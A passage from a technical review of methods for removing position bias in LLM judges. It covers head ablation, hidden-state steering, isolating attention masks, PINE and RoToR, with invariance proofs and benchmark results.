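Random heads are a useful comparison only if researchers test enough sets of them. Alam audited a method that removes heads to reduce social bias, using questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. He counted a reply as unfair if it chose a group. With no heads removed, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unfair replies 76% of the time. He then removed ten random sets of heads, one set per run, from the same layers as the heads the method had selected. In the nine runs with usable output, the rate ranged from 64% to 100%. If he had tested only one random set, he could therefore have seen a large improvement or a large deterioration.

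None of the selected sets of heads reduced unfairness. On Llama-3.1-8B, one set appeared to lower it by 13 points, but 31% of the replies in that run were too unclear to classify. Alam attributed the drop to damage from the ablation and excluded the run. Counting the unclear replies as fair would have made the apparent improvement even larger. The selection also depended heavily on how the published method was interpreted. On Qwen, two reasonable interpretations gave sets of ten heads with only two heads in common.

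Damage could mislead in the same way in tests of position bias in judges, although Alam's study covers neither topic. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have no position gap on average, but its accuracy and order consistency would both be about 50%. The 3% figure for random heads makes general damage a less likely explanation for Mukherjee and Sitaram's result, but does not rule it out, because the top-ranked heads may matter more to judging than random ones. Mukherjee and Sitaram also do not report how much the results varied between random sets. A convincing test would report accuracy, order consistency and the share of unreadable verdicts alongside the position gap.

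### Shifting hidden states

Another approach leaves every head in place and edits hidden states, the vectors that represent each token between layers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and edited the hidden states of three open-weight ones. They compared answers with versions that had the same content but different surface cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. These cues are irrelevant to the answer's quality, but negative notes of this kind lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average.

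To find a bias direction, they took the difference between the judge's hidden states for the two versions and combined it over many answers whose scores had shifted. They also trained classifiers to separate biased from ordinary hidden states. During scoring, they added the resulting unit vector *v* at one layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive α made the judge score a clean answer as if it carried the cue, and a negative α brought the score of a biased answer back close to its original level. Random vectors of the same length changed scores by less than a tenth as much. Vectors for a different bias had an intermediate effect, so the directions were partly specific to each bias.

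The seven biases are prestige, verbosity, bandwagon, authority, sentiment, refinement and diversity. Position bias could not be included because each prompt contains only one answer. Xu and colleagues also present steering as a way to test causes and do not propose it as a repair.

Mukherjee and Sitaram steered pairwise judges using directions for properties such as position and length, and changed about 67% of verdicts. In their clearest attempt to remove a bias this way, they deleted the length direction. This changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, and left agreement with human labels unchanged. They report no equivalent result for deleting a position direction.

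*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) is the nearest precedent for position bias. It identifies individual coordinates of the hidden state that rise or fall steadily with a token's position, and rescales one of them. The method was tested on retrieving information placed anywhere in long prompts, not on judging.

A fixed shift would also be a crude correction for a judge. Suppose the bias *b* is 0.9 for one pair of answers and 0.1 for another, and the shift subtracts the average, 0.5, from both. The first pair still has a bias of 0.4 towards the answer shown first, and the second pair now has a bias of 0.4 towards the answer shown second. The average bias is zero, but the verdict on either pair can still change when the answers swap places.

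## Masks that keep the answers from seeing each other

Rescaling attention, disabling heads and shifting hidden states all leave some influence from answer order. An isolating mask can remove it completely. The mask stops each answer from attending to the other, and both answers start at the same position ID. The model therefore processes each answer as if the other were absent, and can compare them only in the suffix.

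### What each token may attend to

Suppose a prompt has a prefix of 100 tokens, answer X of 50 tokens, answer Y of 80 and a suffix of 20. Under an isolating mask, attention works like this:

| Tokens in | Position IDs | Attend to prefix | Attend to X | Attend to Y | Attend to suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 1–100 | Earlier tokens | No | No | No |
| X | 101–150 | Yes | Earlier tokens | No | No |
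| Y | 101–180 | Yes | No | Earlier tokens | No |
| Suffix | 181–200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Earlier tokens |

Every token also attends to itself. The table differs from the ordinary causal mask in one cell, where the causal mask would let the second answer attend to the first. The suffix starts after the longer answer ends, and generated tokens continue from ID 201 under the same rule as the suffix.

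### Why a swap cannot change the output

The proof goes through the model layer by layer. For each token *i*, the sums in the attention formula run only over the tokens that *i* may attend to. The scaled score between tokens *i* and *j*, written $s_{ij}$, depends only on their vectors and position IDs. At the first layer, every token has the same vector in both orders. If that is true at the start of any layer, there are three cases:

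- A prefix token attends only to the prefix, which the swap does not affect.
- An answer token attends to the prefix and to its own answer. The swap changes neither the vectors nor the position IDs of those tokens.
- A suffix token attends to everything before it. The swap changes only the order in which the software lists the tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Attention therefore gives each token the same output in both orders. The feed-forward networks and normalisation work on one token at a time, so the vectors are also the same at the start of the next layer, and so on up to the verdict. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) proves the attention step this way for any number of segments and calls the method Set-Based Prompting.

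Under this guarantee, an instruction such as "Reply A if the first answer is better" no longer makes sense, because nothing in the model's computation marks either answer as first. Each label must also stay with its answer when the answers are swapped. If the developer always labels the first-listed answer A, a swap changes the text of both segments and the proof no longer applies.

### Why the mask needs shared positions

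If the developer adds the mask but keeps the ordinary position IDs, X has IDs 101–150 when it comes first and 181–230 when it comes second. Its first token is one place after the prefix in the first case and 81 places after it in the second, so RoPE produces different scores between X and the prefix, which changes X's vectors. The distance between X and the suffix also changes, as in the earlier RoPE example.

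Sharing the position IDs under the ordinary causal mask does not work either, because the second answer still attends to the first. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that shared IDs would be enough if the mask also used position IDs instead of the order of tokens in the prompt. A token with ID 105 could then attend to every token in either answer with an ID up to 105, whichever answer came first. But the first token of each answer would attend to the first token of the other, which has the same ID, and this never happens in training. They added the isolating mask so that only tokens after the answers attend to repeated IDs.

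They also tested the two changes separately on 20 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, with the options in normal and reversed order. Changing only the mask narrowed the accuracy gap between the two orders much more than changing only the positions, though the effect varied in size between models. The positions-only version must have kept the ordinary causal mask, since a mask based on shared IDs would have left no gap.

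### Three versions of the method

Masks that isolate parts of the input from each other began as a way to fit more text into a model. In *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022) wanted to show a model more worked examples than its maximum input length allowed. They divided the examples into windows that could not attend to one another and gave every window the same position IDs. The windows shared a single start token because giving each window its own made results worse.

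*Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) has the same aim but makes two different choices. First, it aligns the segments at the end instead of the start. In the example above, X would have IDs 131–180, so both answers would end right before the suffix. With alignment at the start, the shorter answer always ends farther from the verdict. Here, X ends 50 places before the last suffix token and Y ends 20 places before it. This difference could create a length bias, but not a position bias, because it is the same in both orders.

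Second, they reduced the attention that the suffix pays to the segments. With *M* segments, the weights for a suffix token *i* are

$$a_{ij}\propto\begin{cases}M\,e^{s_{ij}} & \text{if } j \text{ is in the suffix}\\ e^{s_{ij}} & \text{if } j \text{ is in a segment}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the exponentiated scores add up to 2 for the suffix and 3 for each answer. With only one answer, 2/5, or 40%, of the suffix's attention would go to the suffix itself. A second answer reduces that share to 2/8, or 25%. Doubling the suffix's weight brings it back to 4/10, or 40%. Hao and colleagues found that without this extra weight, the model concentrated on the examples and neglected the question. The formula has no term for a prefix, so someone adapting it to a judge would have to decide whether to double the weight on the instructions and the question too.

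| Method | Original purpose | Segments aligned at | Shared prefix | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Context Windows | Fitting in more text | The start | Only a start token | Unchanged |
| Structured Prompting | Fitting in more examples | The end | No | Suffix multiplied by *M* |
| Set-Based Prompting | Removing order effects | The start | Yes | Unchanged |

The evidence on alignment is mixed. Ratner and colleagues got better results from aligning the starts. Hao and colleagues found that aligning the ends raised average accuracy on five datasets from 70.9% to 72.5% with one model, but only from 75.4% to 75.6% with another. They made the segments equally long by cutting off the beginning of longer ones, but a judge could not cut answers this way. When they used padding tokens instead and hid them with the mask, the two models scored 72.1% and 75.6%.

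In their usual form, the first two methods guarantee less than Set-Based Prompting, because each segment holds many examples and the order within a segment still matters. They become order-invariant for a judge if each segment holds one answer.

### Comparing only in the suffix

Under the causal mask, the model can compare the second answer with the first at every token of the second answer, in every layer. With an isolating mask, this comparison can happen only at the suffix and the generated tokens.

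Ratner and colleagues measured the effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from two documents. They gave two Jurassic-1 models ten documents, two of which were relevant, either in one sequence or in five isolated windows of two documents each. The table shows the percentage of replies that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Question type | Model | One sequence | Isolated windows |
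|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 7.5 billion parameters | 15.3 | 21.5 |
| Comparison | 17 billion parameters | 20.9 | 28.7 |
| Bridge | 7.5 billion parameters | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Bridge | 17 billion parameters | 27.1 | 24.0 |

Isolating the documents from each other helped with comparison questions, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams. The model can find each number separately and compare them at the end. Isolation hurt performance on bridge questions, such as when the singer of a band was born, where the model has to get the singer's name from one document before it can look for the birth date in the other.

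Judging can resemble either type. If the judge only has to check whether each answer reaches the right result, it can read them separately. But if a correct step in Y shows where X went wrong, the judge would benefit from seeing Y while it reads X. The HotpotQA result suggests that isolation would do more harm in the second case, though that experiment did not involve judging answers.

A judge that writes out its reasoning has more tokens in which to compare the answers, since generated tokens can attend to both, but it is unclear whether this is enough. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, found that isolated windows made step-by-step reasoning on HotpotQA worse because models misunderstood questions and drew false inferences. They also showed that the original tests had left out a simple but strong alternative for classification, in which the model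 runs on each window separately and the predictions are combined with a weighted sum. A judge could similarly score each answer alone and compare the scores, which needs no change to attention.

### Text unlike anything in training

In training, each position ID appears once per text, and later text normally continues from earlier text. Under an isolating mask, the suffix attends to two tokens with ID 101, two with ID 102 and so on. It also attends to two passages that were each encoded without access to the other.

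On classification tasks with more than six classes, Parallel Context Windows raised the average accuracy of three Jurassic-1 models by 7.4 to 8.7 points and that of four LLaMA models by 2.3 to 7.1 points. This shows that models can use text split into windows that cannot attend to each other. But the models also had three times as many examples to learn from, so these results do not measure how much the split itself reduces accuracy.

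Hao and colleagues came closer to measuring how much masking hurts performance when they put a single example in each segment, which makes the method order-invariant. This worked with a 1.3-billion-parameter model but not with a 13-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models rely more on reading examples in sequence, and that ordinary training does not teach models about parallel text. If they are right, masking could hurt performance more in the large models that developers prefer as judges.

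McIlroy-Young and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they hid an answer in one of ten documents. Dividing the documents into a few isolated groups worked better than isolating all ten. They explain this as a tradeoff, since more isolation reduces order dependence but also makes the input less familiar to the model. With only two answers, a pairwise judge can only isolate them or leave them connected.

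### Set-Based Prompting on multiple-choice questions

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, four Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The segments were the answer options, which they put in quotation marks without letter or number labels. The model's choice was the option whose text it gave the highest probability.

Each unmodified model answered the 9,741 everyday questions in CommonsenseQA twice, once with the options in normal order and once with them reversed. For every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the accuracy of Set-Based Prompting was between the share of questions the unmodified model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. Results on MMLU followed a similar pattern at lower accuracy.

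This test is easy to pass. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the judge was right in both orders on 60 and in at least one order on 85, with a mean accuracy of 72.5%. A masked version could score 12 points lower and still fall within the range of 60% to 85%.

A stricter comparison on MMLU tested some of the models on all 24 orders of the options. With Llama 2, Set-Based Prompting scored within or above the middle half of the 24 results. With Llama 3, it scored as low as the worst order.

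"Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning" suggests three reasons why Set-Based Prompting lowers accuracy: the model does less computation, the tokens in one option have no information about the others, and the input is unfamiliar. The evidence for the third comes from Llama 3 on MMLU. The instruction-tuned version scored much higher than the base version when a question counted as correct if the model got it right in at least one order, but the two scored almost the same under Set-Based Prompting. Masked inputs may therefore cancel some of the benefit of instruction tuning, which would matter for judges because most are instruction-tuned.

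The method did better on a sentiment task in which the segments were four labeled examples. Its accuracy there was often higher than the share of questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in at least one order of the examples.

### Much larger losses in a later comparison

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, compared masked methods with unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found far larger losses. On MMLU, they averaged accuracy over different orders of the options. They also used 2,655 questions from NaturalQuestions, each with 10, 20 or 30 documents of which one contained the answer, and counted a reply as correct if it included that answer. These are the scores in per cent, with the document scores averaged over the positions of the relevant document:

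| Method | MMLU | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.5 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Parallel Context Windows | 56.1 | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 31.6 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Set-Based Prompting did only slightly better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing. Its document scores fell steeply as the number of segments grew, but the number of segments cannot fully explain its losses, because it lost 34 points on MMLU with four segments and only 10 points with ten documents. A judge with only two answers would therefore not necessarily lose little.

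The newer model may account for some of the gap between these results and the original ones, since Llama 3 was also the weakest case for McIlroy-Young and colleagues. The format also differed, because Yoon and colleagues put a letter at the start of each option and scored the model on which letter it chose. The model had to connect each letter with its option, although all four letters had the same position ID. The letters also explain why accuracy under Set-Based Prompting still varied with order, from 31.1% in the original order to 33.0% in reverse, since an option that moves gets a new letter. With unnumbered documents, the score was the same wherever the relevant document was placed.

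However, labels alone are not a convincing explanation. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added numbers to the options on 20 MMLU subjects, accuracy rose both with and without their method. In Yoon and colleagues' test, Parallel Context Windows reached 56.1% with the same letters.

That last score is also surprising because it is 24 points higher than under Set-Based Prompting, although each option should have the same vectors in both methods. Parallel Context Windows has no place for a shared prefix, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the question in every window. The main difference is that the suffix attends to four copies of the question instead of one, and it is hard to see why this would raise accuracy so much. With 30 documents, the same workaround gives the suffix 30 copies of the instructions, which may have contributed to the score of 2.0%. Details of format and software could therefore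 cause much of the loss in both methods, and no published experiment appears to have separated their effect from that of isolation.

The MMLU and document scores are thus poor predictors of how much accuracy a judge would lose, so Wang and colleagues tested masked methods on judging separately. Fine-tuning is an option where the model can be retrained. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, recovered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on masked prompts, but only with a training objective that widened the gap between the scores of right and wrong options.

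## Two-way attention between answers with re-assigned positions

An isolating mask makes a judge order-invariant by stopping each answer from attending to the other. A judge can also be order-invariant when both answers attend to each other. PINE (position-invariant inference), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, takes this approach. It needs no training, and it lets the model compare the answers at every answer token in every layer, not only in the suffix.

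### Opening the mask in both directions

To use Wang and colleagues' published code, the developer first splits the prompt into a prefix, a list of segments whose order should not matter, and a suffix. For a judge, the instructions and the question go in the prefix, and the two answers are the segments. The suffix can be as short as a single end marker.

PINE then changes the causal mask so that the two answers can attend to each other. Normally, the second answer can attend to the first but not the reverse. Within its own answer, a token still attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The prefix still cannot attend to the answers, and the suffix still attends to everything before it.

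Wang and colleagues kept attention causal inside each answer because word order there carries meaning.

The split into prefix, segments and suffix also limits which prompts the method can handle. Yoon and colleagues point out that current order-invariant methods cannot handle several sets of interchangeable segments with ordered text between them. If a judging prompt contains worked examples, each with its own pair of answers, PINE can make the verdict independent of answer order for only one of those pairs.

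### Placing each answer last

A two-way mask causes a problem with position IDs. In an ordinary model, a token has the same ID when it attends to other tokens (as a query) and when other tokens attend to it (as a key). The causal mask stops a query from attending to later keys, so the distance between query and key is never negative in training. It would be negative if the first answer attended to the second with the original IDs.

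PINE avoids this by letting a token's position ID depend on which token is attending to it. When an answer's tokens are the queries, PINE places that answer last and the other answer between it and the prefix.

Suppose the prefix has 10 tokens, answer X has 4 and answer Y has 6. Counting from 0, the prefix has IDs 0–9 and the suffix starts at ID 20. The answers get these IDs:

| Tokens that attend | IDs of the prefix | IDs of X | IDs of Y |
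|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0–9 | Masked | Masked |
| X | 0–9 | 16–19 | 10–15 |
| Y | 0–9 | 10–13 | 14–19 |
| Suffix, if X ranks higher | 0–9 | 16–19 | 10–15 |
| Suffix, if Y ranks higher | 0–9 | 10–13 | 14–19 |

For example, when the second token of X is the query, it has ID 17 and attends to the prefix, all of Y at 10–15, and the first two tokens of X at 16 and 17. When the third token of Y is the query, it has ID 16 and the second token of X has ID 11, so the distance between them is 5. The software leaves the tokens in place and changes only the position IDs, which determine how far RoPE rotates each query and key.

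The table applies whichever answer the developer lists first. With only two answers, the other answer can be placed before the attending one in only one way, so the ranking in the last two rows affects only the suffix and the generated tokens.

With three or more segments, the ranking also affects the segments. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-token prefix and three documents of two tokens each. Counting from 1, the first document's tokens have position IDs 6–7 when it attends to itself, 2–3 when the second document attends to it, and 4–5 when the third does.

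For two answers, X's row in the table gives the IDs that an ordinary prompt would use if Y came first and X second, and Y's row gives the IDs for the opposite order. In the first layer, every answer token therefore gets exactly the output it would get in an ordinary prompt where its answer came second.

In an ordinary prompt with X second, Y's vectors contain no information about X, because Y came first. Under PINE, Y attends to X in the first layer, so in the second layer X attends to vectors from Y that already contain information about X. This never happens under a causal mask, so it never happened in training.

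### Ranking the answers for the suffix

A suffix token attends to both answers, so one of them has to be nearer. PINE puts the more important answer nearer, and it measures importance by how much attention the token would pay to each answer without any position encoding. For a suffix token *i* and an answer *A* with |*A*| tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(i,A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}p_{ij}$$

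where $p_{ij}$ is the usual softmax attention weight, computed from the query and key before RoPE rotates them. When a whole segment is attending, which matters only with three or more segments, PINE adds up these scores over the segment's tokens.

Dividing by |*A*| prevents longer answers from ranking higher only because they have more tokens. Suppose that in one head, a suffix token's unrotated weights on X are 0.03, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.06, and its weights on Y are 0.08 for one token and 0.02 for each of the other five.

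| Way of combining the weights | X | Y | Nearer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, as in PINE | 0.04 | 0.03 | X |
| Sum | 0.16 | 0.18 | Y |
| Maximum | 0.06 | 0.08 | Y |

Wang and colleagues tried all three in pilot experiments but give no figures. Using the sum turned position bias into length bias. Using the maximum was noticeably worse than averaging, possibly because unimportant tokens added noise. In the example, the token of Y with a weight of 0.08 might be a comma.

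Length can still affect the ranking after averaging. If someone added six filler tokens to Y that attracted almost no attention, Y's score would fall from 0.03 to about 0.015, although its useful content would be unchanged. Padding can therefore move an answer farther from the verdict. Averaging also affects only the position IDs that PINE assigns. Once they are assigned, a longer answer can still receive more total attention because it has more tokens.

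After ranking the answers, PINE rotates the queries and keys using the new position IDs and computes attention in the usual way. It repeats the ranking for every suffix and generated token in every head and layer, so X might be nearer in one head and Y in the next. A judge with 1,024 heads in total that writes 100 tokens would rank the answers more than 100,000 times for those tokens alone.

The position encoding still has an effect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They guarantee only that the output does not depend on input order. If a head attends more strongly to nearby text, it will give the higher-ranked answer a further advantage, even if that answer attracted attention because of a mistake. This advantage stays with the same answer after a swap, so an order-consistency test cannot detect it.

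### Why a swap cannot change the output

The proof for the isolating mask relied on position IDs fixed in advance. PINE's IDs depend on a ranking, so the proof for PINE also has to show that the ranking is the same in both orders.

Wang and colleagues first prove a lemma about a single attention layer. If each token has the same query, key and value in both orders, then it also has the same attention output in both orders. As under the isolating mask, the swap does not affect prefix tokens. That leaves the answers and the suffix:

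- A token in X attends to the prefix, all of Y, and X up to itself. The table gives these tokens the same IDs in both orders. The same reasoning applies to Y.
- A suffix token ranks the answers using queries and keys that do not yet contain any position information. These are the same in both orders, so the ranking and the IDs are too.

The attention formula therefore adds up the same terms in both orders.

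The rest of the proof is the same layer-by-layer argument as for the isolating mask, with this lemma as the attention step. The vectors therefore stay the same in both orders through the final layer, so the scores for the next token are also the same.

If the judge always picks the highest-scoring token, it writes the same first token in both orders. That token then counts as part of the suffix, and the same argument applies to the next token. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature 0, which makes the judge pick tokens this way. With random sampling, the probabilities would be the same in both orders, but two runs could still produce different replies. The proof also assumes that each label moves with its answer and that the two importance scores are never tied.

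In one example, the judge Qwen1.5-7B-Chat compared two answers to the question of who created Superman. One gave the creators' names and the year, and the other added details about the first comic. The unmodified judge chose the shorter answer in one order and the longer answer in the other. With PINE, it chose the longer answer.

### What each part of the method contributes to the proof

The proof needs the new mask, the re-assigned positions, and the use of both in every layer. The 10-token example shows what goes wrong if any one is missing.

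If the developer re-assigns the positions but keeps the causal mask, the last token of X attends to 14 tokens when X comes first (10 in the prefix and 4 in X). When X comes second, that token attends to 20, because Y is also visible. The attention sums for the two orders contain different terms, so the lemma fails in the first layer.

If the developer uses the two-way mask with the original IDs, X attends to the same tokens in both orders but at different distances. When X comes first, its first token has ID 10 and Y's first token has ID 14, a distance of −4. After the swap, X's first token has ID 16 and Y's has ID 10, a distance of 6, so RoPE produces different attention scores.

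For re-assigning the positions to help, PINE has to compute importance before rotating the queries and keys. Otherwise, the scores would depend on the original position IDs, and swapping the answers could change their ranking.

The method also has to run in every layer. Suppose layer 20 of 32 uses ordinary attention. Its inputs are the same in both orders, but its outputs differ. From layer 21 onwards, PINE receives different vectors for the two orders, so the lemma no longer applies and PINE's rankings may differ too. Leaving even one head unchanged has the same effect.

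### Whether a causal model could undo the order itself

A model could become order-invariant without a new mask if it learned to rearrange the answers internally into a fixed order, such as alphabetical, before comparing them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proved that a simplified causal model cannot perform this kind of rearrangement.

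In their task, the model receives a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, and has to restore the original list so that the vectors of successive tokens contain the items in the right order. They prove that for any number of layers, any attention weights and any shuffle that changes the order, the model fails to restore at least one list.

This is because a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens, and every such shuffle moves at least one item to an earlier place. Suppose the description of the shuffle occupies places 1 and 2 of the input, Y is in place 3 and X is in place 4. To restore the original order, X then Y, in successive places, the model has to put X in place 3 or earlier. But the causal mask prevents those places from receiving information from place 4, however many layers the model has.

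The proof concerns a model that has only attention layers and gives each position a separate coordinate instead of using RoPE's rotations. The theorem does not cover feed-forward networks, but they would be unlikely to get around the obstacle because they cannot move information between tokens. The task is easier than a judge's in one respect, since the model gets a description of the shuffle, whereas a judge would have to work out which answer should go first.

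Alur and colleagues also found two ways to make the task possible. One is to remove the causal mask, after which two layers are enough. The first layer copies the relevant part of the description next to each item, and the second copies each item to the place where it belongs. In a small experiment with lists of ten items, they trained the same model with and without the mask. Its mean squared error was about 2.5 with the mask, no better than guessing, and about 0.00015 without it.

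The other way is to keep the causal mask and add blank "scratch" tokens after the list. Two layers are again enough, because the scratch tokens can attend to every item. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why models reason better when they write intermediate tokens before answering.

This second result shows why the theorem does not rule out an order-invariant judge with a causal mask. A judge gives its verdict in the suffix, where it can attend to both answers much as the scratch tokens can, so it does not have to rewrite the answers in their original places. Alur and colleagues describe restoring a fixed order as sufficient to guarantee invariance, which leaves other ways open. The theorem concerns what the weights can express, not how consistent a trained judge will be.

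Under a causal mask, the first answer's vectors contain nothing about the second answer. If answer X's vectors must be the same in both orders, they cannot contain anything about answer Y even when X comes second, and the same applies to Y's vectors. The answer tokens' vectors can therefore be order-invariant under a causal mask only if the model processes each answer as if the other were absent. A two-way mask removes this restriction, so PINE can keep these vectors order-invariant and still compare the answers within the answer tokens.

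### Tests of the mask and the ranking

Wang and colleagues tested their design choices on document question answering, not on judging. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10 or 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. PINE did much better than the methods that isolate the documents. Compared with the unmodified model's average, it scored 1.2 points higher with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable when there are many documents to rank.

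They also ran two variants that kept the two-way mask:

| Variant | Result compared with PINE | Order-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Documents keep their input positions as keys | 0.3 points lower on average, 1.5 lower with 20 documents | No |
| More important documents go farther from the query | Worse | Yes |

Wang and colleagues expected reversed sorting to do worse, because RoPE tends to favour nearby text and reversed sorting would work against the model's own attention. The result supports this. But the small gap for the first variant suggests that most of PINE's advantage over isolation comes from the mask, and that the re-assigned positions mainly provide the guarantee of invariance. Wang and colleagues say that a developer who does not need strict invariance could keep the input positions and avoid the computation needed for sorting. In a judge, the order of the answers could then affect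 the verdict again through those positions.

Yoon and colleagues provide independent evidence for the two-way mask. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, Yoon and colleagues measured PINE at 63.6%, about two points below the unmodified model and twice the score of Set-Based Prompting. On document questions, averaged over the positions of the relevant document, PINE even beat the unmodified model, although its lead shrank as the number of documents grew:

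| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |

PINE did not improve every model. With PINE, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat averaged 65.7% with 10 documents and 56.0% with 30, slightly below the unmodified model's 66.2% and 57.7%. The large gap between PINE and Set-Based Prompting is also hard to attribute to the mask alone, since differences in prompt format and software may have caused some of Set-Based Prompting's losses.

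Wang and colleagues also tested PINE on other kinds of segments in two smaller experiments. The first used 95 maths problems in which some conditions could be reordered without affecting the solution. PINE raised accuracy by 12.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model and by 5.3 points with the 110-billion-parameter version. Because the set is small, these gains amount to 12 and 5 more problems solved. The second experiment used a small model they had trained to generate molecules with six specified properties, which could be given in any order. With PINE, the molecules came closer to the specified values on five of the six properties.

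None of these tests shows how two-way attention affects a judge, which has to weigh two long segments against each other. Results from RewardBench, a judging benchmark, are more relevant. PINE had higher overall accuracy there than the isolating methods with both models in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On their code page, they recommend PINE only for capable models and for tasks with a position bias, and warn that weaker models may lose accuracy when they have many segments to process.

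The case for ranking by importance is weaker than the case for the two-way mask. Yoon and colleagues argue that re-ranking the segments for every token, head and layer takes the model too far from its training, in which the order of the text never changes from one head to the next. In a pairwise judge, the answers' own positions are fixed, so this criticism applies only to the suffix and generated tokens, but those tokens produce the verdict. The proof also doesn't require importance scores, because it works with any ranking that ignores the original order. Yoon and colleagues mostly got better results on document questions when they used one fixed order throughout the model.

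## Ordering the answers by a fixed rule

RoToR, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps PINE's two-way attention but orders the answers only once, based on their text, and uses that order throughout the model.

### One order, rotated for each segment

Yoon and colleagues tried three rules for ordering the segments. The simplest is an alphabetical sort that compares tokens by their numbers in the model's vocabulary instead of by their letters. The second uses MonoT5, a small separate model for ranking search results, to score how relevant each segment is to the question. The third sorts the same way as the first, but replaces each token's number with one based on how rare the token is.

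As in PINE, each segment has to come last when its own tokens attend. RoToR arranges this by joining the two ends of the order to form a ring. Suppose a 10-token prefix comes before three documents of five tokens each, which begin with "Berlin", "Lima" and "Oslo":

| Tokens that attend | Document at IDs 10–14 | Document at IDs 15–19 | Document at IDs 20–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Lima | Oslo | Berlin |
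| Lima | Oslo | Berlin | Lima |
| Oslo | Berlin | Lima | Oslo |
| Suffix and generated tokens | Berlin | Lima | Oslo |

Each document's row starts with the next document on the ring and ends with the document itself. The suffix always gets the alphabetical order.

The proof for PINE also works for RoToR. The rule uses only the documents' text, so changing their input order does not change any position ID in the table. An alphabetical sort can tie only if two documents are identical, in which case their order does not matter.

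Yoon and colleagues chose a fixed order to keep the model closer to its training than PINE's re-ranking does. Under PINE, the Oslo document may be nearest to a suffix token in one head and farthest in the next. RoToR keeps the unfamiliar two-way mask but gives the suffix one stable order. It also runs faster than PINE because it does not compute importance scores.

Yoon and colleagues compared perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, to see which method stays closer to training. Lower perplexity suggests the input is more like the training data. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 20 documents, perplexity was 6.65 under RoToR and 6.91 under PINE, so the model gave each token about 4% more probability on average under RoToR. The difference supports the fixed order, but it is small. They give no figure for the unmodified model, so it is unclear how far either method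 is from normal.

### Results on documents, facts and exam questions

None of the available results for RoToR come from judging. The first set uses the same document questions as the earlier comparisons of PINE with isolating masks. These are the scores in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the positions of the relevant document:

| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
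|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| RoToR, A–Z | 61.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| RoToR, Z–A | 61.8 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| RoToR, relevance | 61.3 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| RoToR, token frequency | 61.1 | 59.9 | 59.6 |

RoToR beat PINE with every ordering rule, and the A–Z version's lead grew from 2.7 points with 10 documents to 4.9 with 30. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, RoToR led by about two points with 10 and 20 documents.

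The choice of rule still affected the score. With Qwen1.5-4B-Chat and 30 documents, RoToR scored 44.7% when it sorted the documents A–Z, below PINE's 46.4% and the unmodified model's 47.0%. It scored 50.6% when it sorted them by relevance. Both versions are order-invariant by construction, so the difference of almost six points came only from the fixed order each one used.

The second test used Mintaka, a set of questions that the model answers from a list of facts such as "Super Bowl XLII, winner, New York Giants". With 30 facts per question, Yoon and colleagues counted a reply as accurate if it contained the correct answer, and averaged the results over three random shuffles of the facts:

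| Model | Unmodified | PINE | RoToR, A–Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 30.1 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 31.4 | 32.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 41.0 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 |

RoToR scored highest with every model, though its lead over PINE was at most 1.9 points and only 0.2 with the largest Llama model.

However, both methods lowered accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU. The table gives averages over the 23 ways to reorder the four options. The last column shows Selective Routing, which combines RoToR with the unmodified model.

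| Model | Unmodified | PINE | RoToR, A–Z | RoToR with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 52.6 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 58.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

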